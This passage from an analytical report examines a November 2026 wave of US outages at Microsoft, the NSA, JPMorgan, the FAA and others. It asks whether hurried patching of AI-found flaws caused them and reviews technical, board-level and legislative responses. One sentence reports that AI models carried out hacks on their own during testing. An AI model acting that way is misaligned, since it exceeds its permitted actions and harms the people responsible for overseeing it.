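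The main reply to the sceptics, which follows Clayton's account, is that shared pressure to change systems can link outages with different immediate causes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, Adam Segal, director of the think tank's cyber policy programme, accepted that the public evidence pointed to unconnected events. But he saw a common pressure to patch quickly, and suggested changing Silicon Valley's motto "move fast and break things" to "move fast and fix things, but still break them inadvertently". Arun Sundararajan of New York University made a similar point in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

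Breck-McKye thought the failures he had seen by November 15 looked "uncannily" alike, though they had no known immediate cause in common. He attributed the resemblance to a breakdown in the way people build software, and he called AI both a cause and a symptom of that breakdown. If he is right, the outages share an underlying cause that would remain even if AI models stopped finding flaws.

The companies' brief statements, such as Apple's reference to an "internal update", can't settle the argument because they may leave out the reason for a change. Vasant Dhar, also of New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. His complaint is too sweeping in Microsoft's case, but it applies to the sceptics as much as to their opponents. Sceptics who don't know why Apple made its update can't be sure that the reason was ordinary.

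Coincidence and patching could also each explain part of the week. If security patches caused the failures at the NSA and JPMorgan, coincidence would have to explain only the other five outages. At an average of 1.17 outages a week, the chance of at least one week with five or more in a year of separate weeks is about 30%, compared with 1.1% for seven or more. The sceptics therefore don't have to rule out patching in every case, and proof that it caused a couple of the outages would not show that it caused the rest.

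### What each side would have to show

To show that the week was a coincidence, the sceptics would need a list of all US outages over several years that met a fixed threshold, such as lasting at least an hour and affecting at least 100,000 people. The list would show how often a week like November's occurs. They would also need the organisations' records of what they changed and why, because hurried patches could have caused some of the outages even if the total was normal.

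Supporters of the patching claim would need those same records to test its four conditions. To show that patching had raised the risk of outages in general, they would also have to compare organisations that installed many urgent fixes with similar ones that installed few. If both groups had outages equally often, the number of urgent fixes would be a poor explanation.

A simpler test is to count major outages over the next 12 weeks. Nicole Perlroth, the former New York Times reporter, called the November outages "just the opening chapter", according to Lichtenberg. At Downdetector's typical rate, about 14 major outages should occur in that period. If the rate has doubled, there should be about 28, which would very rarely happen by chance alone. But a 20% increase would bring the total to only about 17, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

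## What organisations and lawmakers were urged to change

Much of the advice given after the outages is sound whatever caused them. On November 17, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged organisations to prepare for technical failures of every kind. Starks (2026) reported in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* that Andersen thought the "vulnpocalypse", the flood of flaws that AI models are finding, might have overshadowed this need. A week later, DiMolfetta reported the former officials' warning that quick fixes could raise the risk of downtime "if practitioners are not careful". Care takes several forms, and each would have helped with some of the November failures but not others.

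### Advice for technical staff

Ranking flaws by how dangerous they are lets engineers rush only the most urgent patches. CISA's June directive does this for civilian agencies by reserving its three-day deadline for the worst flaws. Ranking might have helped most at the NSA. Outsiders can't easily reach NSANet, so engineers there could probably have taken the time to test a patch for a PHP flaw that was an emergency on a public website. Ranking would have made no difference at the FAA, where the contractor was installing equipment.

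To prevent outages, Federal Trade Commission staff recommend testing software rigorously and installing it in stages (FTC, 2024). A staged rollout might have helped the NSA, where some systems did not restart properly after patching. Restarting one server of each kind first would probably have exposed the problem, if the agency had more than one of each.

A standard staged rollout would not have caught Microsoft's defect, which stayed hidden until traffic was unusually heavy. Engineers might have caught it with a stricter rollout that sent a few of the updated servers a third more traffic than normal during some busy days in July. Those servers might have locked up while the rest kept working. The FTC's staff also recommended testing settings as thoroughly as code, the advice that best fits the overlooked router setting at the FAA.

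A tested way to undo a change limits the damage when testing misses a fault. Microsoft needed 15 hours to start installing its correction, partly because the July fix was too old to reverse quickly. Keeping a working copy of the earlier software and practising how to restore it would have saved some of that time, but engineers would still have had to work out which of several months' changes to reverse.

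At El Dorado, technicians might have undone the change by simply disconnecting the new device. A rule that they reverse the latest change first and investigate afterwards might have shortened the ground stop. But someone would have had to link work at a radio site in Arkansas to failures at control centres hundreds of miles away, and L3Harris also had to block the equipment in Amarillo.

Engineers can sometimes protect a system from a flaw until the patch is ready, for example by filtering out web requests that look like attempts to exploit it or by switching off the vulnerable feature. This gives them time to test the patch, but the temporary protection is itself a hurried change. In December 2025, Cloudflare was adjusting its filters to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, when a related settings change broke many of those customers' sites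 for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had applied the change to all its servers within seconds instead of in stages.

Limiting the number of simultaneous changes most directly addresses the congressional official's complaint about "a lot of patches all at once". With fewer changes in each maintenance window, engineers can more easily tell which one caused a problem. A limit might have helped the NSA if its engineers were installing a large batch. At Microsoft, it would have worked only if it also covered automatic changes, because software moved the Teams traffic when planned maintenance had already reduced the gateway's capacity.

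Limits on the number of patches also create queues. A team that allows itself ten patches a week needs six weeks to clear a backlog of 60, even if no more arrive. It therefore also has to rank patches by urgency, or an urgent fix could wait behind dozens of trivial ones.

### Advice for company boards

A board can decide how much of the company stops when one supplier fails, even though it can't review individual patches. Microsoft's outage left customers without their usual email for up to a day. A standby email service from another company would have let their staff exchange urgent messages. The service costs money all year, and someone has to keep its address list current, so a smaller company might reasonably cover only the people who handle payments and emergencies.

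Losing the sign-in system would be worse than losing email, because many people would also lose access to other companies' software that accepts a Microsoft account. Most people could evidently still sign in during the November outage, since Teams chats and meetings mostly kept working. A common precaution is an emergency administrator account that doesn't rely on the normal sign-in process, with its password locked in a safe. Switching suppliers is harder, and the FTC's staff acknowledged that a lack of competition can threaten resilience.

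A backup communication system should not depend on the system it is meant to replace. Teams chat was useful to many companies on November 12, but it came from the same supplier as the system it was replacing and had moved to the same servers the evening before. A paper list of mobile numbers would have been safer, as long as someone had kept it up to date as staff left.

Manual procedures would have helped United in particular, because a trained ground team could perhaps have worked out the weights by hand for some of the flights waiting at their gates. But the outage lasted about 100 minutes, so a team that needed half an hour to start would have had little more than an hour to do this. A wrong weight is dangerous, and in an outage that short, waiting may well be better than asking people to do calculations they last practised years ago.

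Chase branches could have kept a procedure for paying out small amounts of cash, say up to $200 a customer, while the computers were down. The bank would have lost some money to fraud and overdrawn accounts, but it would have had a better answer for customers who disputed its statement that they could still access their funds.

Any of these plans can fail if people first try it in an emergency. GAO (2024), a review by Congress's audit office after the CrowdStrike failure, listed poor contingency planning among the weaknesses that make such risks harder to reduce. Rehearsals should also cover recovery, because a rush of returning users strained both Microsoft's servers and NSANet as service resumed.

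Some of the advice to boards came from companies that sell related products or services. Matthew Andriani, whose company sells tests, advised boards to find out whether services would survive an outage, which they can do cheaply without buying his company's tests. Anthropic, which sells AI that fixes flaws, advised shorter patch testing, which is riskier for a company that can only test faster by testing less.

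Boards may also ask about the patch backlog, but the number of patches waiting is a poor measure of risk. A bank with 5,000 minor flaws on internal machines may be safer than one with 50, if three of the 50 are on its public website and attackers already use them. A board learns more by asking how long flaws like those three stay open and which systems staff can't patch at all. It should also ask how many patches staff installed without the normal tests and how many of those they later had to reverse. If the backlog is shrinking only because staff are skipping more tests, the bank is more likely to have an outage caused by a faulty patch.

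### The House bill of November 18

The main legislative response to appear during the week of the outages was a bipartisan House bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill also proposes safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. It is probably the new House bill that Stanciuc mentioned on the same day as DiMolfetta's report.

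The government previously had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was set up in 2022 to study major security incidents. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to Exchange Online. That review took about eight months, and the board could not compel companies to hand over records. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

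A new board could not have prevented the November outages, but it might find out what Microsoft's July fix was for or what Apple's internal update changed. To do that, it would need a remit that covers accidents as well as attacks, and preferably the legal power its predecessor lacked. As far as anyone knows, no federal AI agent was involved in the failures, so the safeguards for AI agents would have made no difference. Closer coordination with CISA could help suppliers agree on which fixes are urgent, but there is no sign that such disagreements caused any of the outages.

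Andrew Garbarino of New York, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, announced legislation on the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity mission that same Wednesday, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. This could be the same bill, since CISA is part of the department. But the announcement described the effort as led by Republicans, while DiMolfetta's headline called the bill bipartisan, so there may be two.

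Neither seems to have got far. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page, a dated list of announcements, shows no vote on such a bill between November 18 and December 3. Time is also short. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes the lame-duck session that remains before Democrats take over both chambers. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January.

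The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a hearing for December 10 on AI threats, encryption and major IT failures. The committee's *Not If, But When* notice lists witnesses from the security companies Dragos and Armadin, an industry coalition and the AI Now Institute, a research group. None represents an organisation whose systems failed in November, so the hearing is more likely to produce advice than new facts about the causes.

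Lawmakers also disagree about whether they need new laws. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. The Democrats were reacting to AI models that had carried out hacks on their own during testing, which is a different problem from rushed patches. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, similarly described members of a House Oversight subcommittee who thought current law might be enough.

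In testimony to two Oversight subcommittees, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, used one of the outages and three cyber incidents to illustrate the problems facing cybersecurity. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he asked Congress to "shore up our institutions", a request that is hard to disagree with but too general to give engineers much to act on.

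### Disclosure, outage reports and old systems

Senator Mark Warner wanted a law that would make companies disclose AI vulnerabilities. "AI vulnerabilities" could mean flaws in AI systems or flaws that AI models find in other software. If it means the second, a law that made companies record who or what found each flaw could settle an open question about whether AI had found the PHP flaws that NSA engineers were patching.

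It would help the engineers less. Attackers seem to use AI-found flaws about as often as any others, so knowing whether AI found a flaw doesn't help anyone decide what to patch first. The timing of disclosure matters more to engineers. Researchers normally tell the developer privately and allow time for a patch, often 90 days, before they publish. A law that shortened this period would add to the rush, and one that lengthened it would leave users unaware for longer of flaws that attackers may have found on their own.

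An earlier House AI bill would instead help developers fix flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, under the bill, CISA would give US developers of critical open-source software grants for patching and maintenance, and AI companies would have to let these developers use their advanced flaw-finding models. This help is needed, since developers had patched few of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. But every extra patch is one more for banks and airlines to install. The grants would do most to prevent outages if developers spent part of the money on testing.

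Lawmakers mostly ask for explanations of outages case by case. Representative Maxine Waters asked banks for a public timeline, Senator Josh Hawley asked for a briefing, and Garbarino had requested briefings from Verizon and the telecoms regulator in January after another nationwide outage. US banks must already tell their regulators about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, but those notices are confidential. The rule can cover a failed upgrade as well as an attack.

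Even a short public report could be useful. JPMorgan could say, without helping attackers, whether the software that failed had changed that day, whether the change fixed a vulnerability, and which tests had been skipped. The NSA could give the same answers to the intelligence committees in private. Reports with a fixed set of questions would also let readers compare outages across companies, which they can't do from press statements about "a technical issue".

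Companies may be less honest if a report exposes them to lawsuits. Aviation has long dealt with this by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame, and investigators of computer failures could do the same. Microsoft was unusually candid in its report without such protection, but its customers had contracts and could switch to other suppliers.

In a June letter, described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for stronger rules on bank supervision, on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and on oversight of suppliers. She also criticised the administration for cutting CISA's workforce by almost a third. Supplier oversight could have helped at JPMorgan if the bug came from a supplier, which is unknown. Rules on fixing vulnerabilities could help or do harm, because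 a regulator that checks only how fast a bank patches gives it a reason to skip tests.

Replacing legacy systems would remove the equipment that is hardest to patch, and the administration gave this as the reason for its FAA funding request. The ground stop can be used to argue both for and against replacement, because old routers failed while they were being replaced. A programme that pays for new equipment but not for the extra inspectors and test laboratories would repeat the conditions at El Dorado many times.

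### A week of testing or a week of exposure

Almost all of this advice involves a trade-off between testing patches thoroughly and installing them quickly. If a bank tests a patch for another week, it is less likely to break its own services, but attackers have another week to use the flaw. Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial technology blog, suggested that CISA's directive could become a template for obligations on private companies. Such obligations would put speed first for the most dangerous flaws, even at a bank whose systems could not safely be patched that quickly.

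To choose for itself, the bank has to estimate how likely the patch is to cause an outage with and without the extra testing, how likely someone is to break in through the flaw during the delay, and what an outage and a break-in would each cost. Waiting makes sense if the expected saving from fewer outages is larger than the expected loss from more break-ins.

Suppose an outage would cost the bank $20 million, and a week of testing would cut the chance of one from 2% to 0.5%. The testing would then save an expected $300,000 (1.5% of $20 million). If a break-in would cost $500 million, a 0.06% chance of one during that week would cancel out the saving. These figures are invented, and the table shows how the best choice depends on the flaw.

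| Flaw | Chance of a break-in during the week | Expected cost of waiting a week | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an internal server, no known attacks | 0.01% | $50,000 | Test for a week |
| On a public website, no known attacks | 0.2% | $1 million | Test for a day |
| On a public website, attackers already using it | 2% | $10 million | Patch now |
| The same, behind a filter that stops 99% of attacks | 0.02% | $100,000 | Test for a week |

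The second row is there because testing usually finds the worst problems early. If the first day of testing cuts the chance of an outage from 2% to 1%, it saves $200,000 and costs about $143,000 in added exposure. The other six days save only another $100,000 and cost about $857,000. A bank that considers only a full week of testing or none would miss the better option of testing for one day.

If the bank can reverse a bad patch in minutes, so that an outage costs $1 million instead of $20 million, the week of testing is worth only $15,000. The bank would then do better not to wait a full week, even for the flaw on the internal server. Practising rollback therefore makes fast patching safer, and it is probably more useful than arguing over each deadline.

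The cost of a break-in is often the hardest number to estimate. NSANet seems to belong in the first row, because outsiders can't easily attack it, but a thief who copied the NSA's secrets could do far more than $500 million of damage. If the damage were $50 billion, even a 0.01% chance of a break-in during a week's delay would give that delay an expected cost of $5 million, and the engineers would be right to hurry. The chance of a break-in can also jump once a patch is public.

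A company also tends to count only its own losses. A slowdown at Chase can make a tenant's rent arrive late at another bank, and customers whose records are stolen can suffer for years. These people had no say in the bank's decision, so the cheapest choice for the bank may not be the best one for everyone else.
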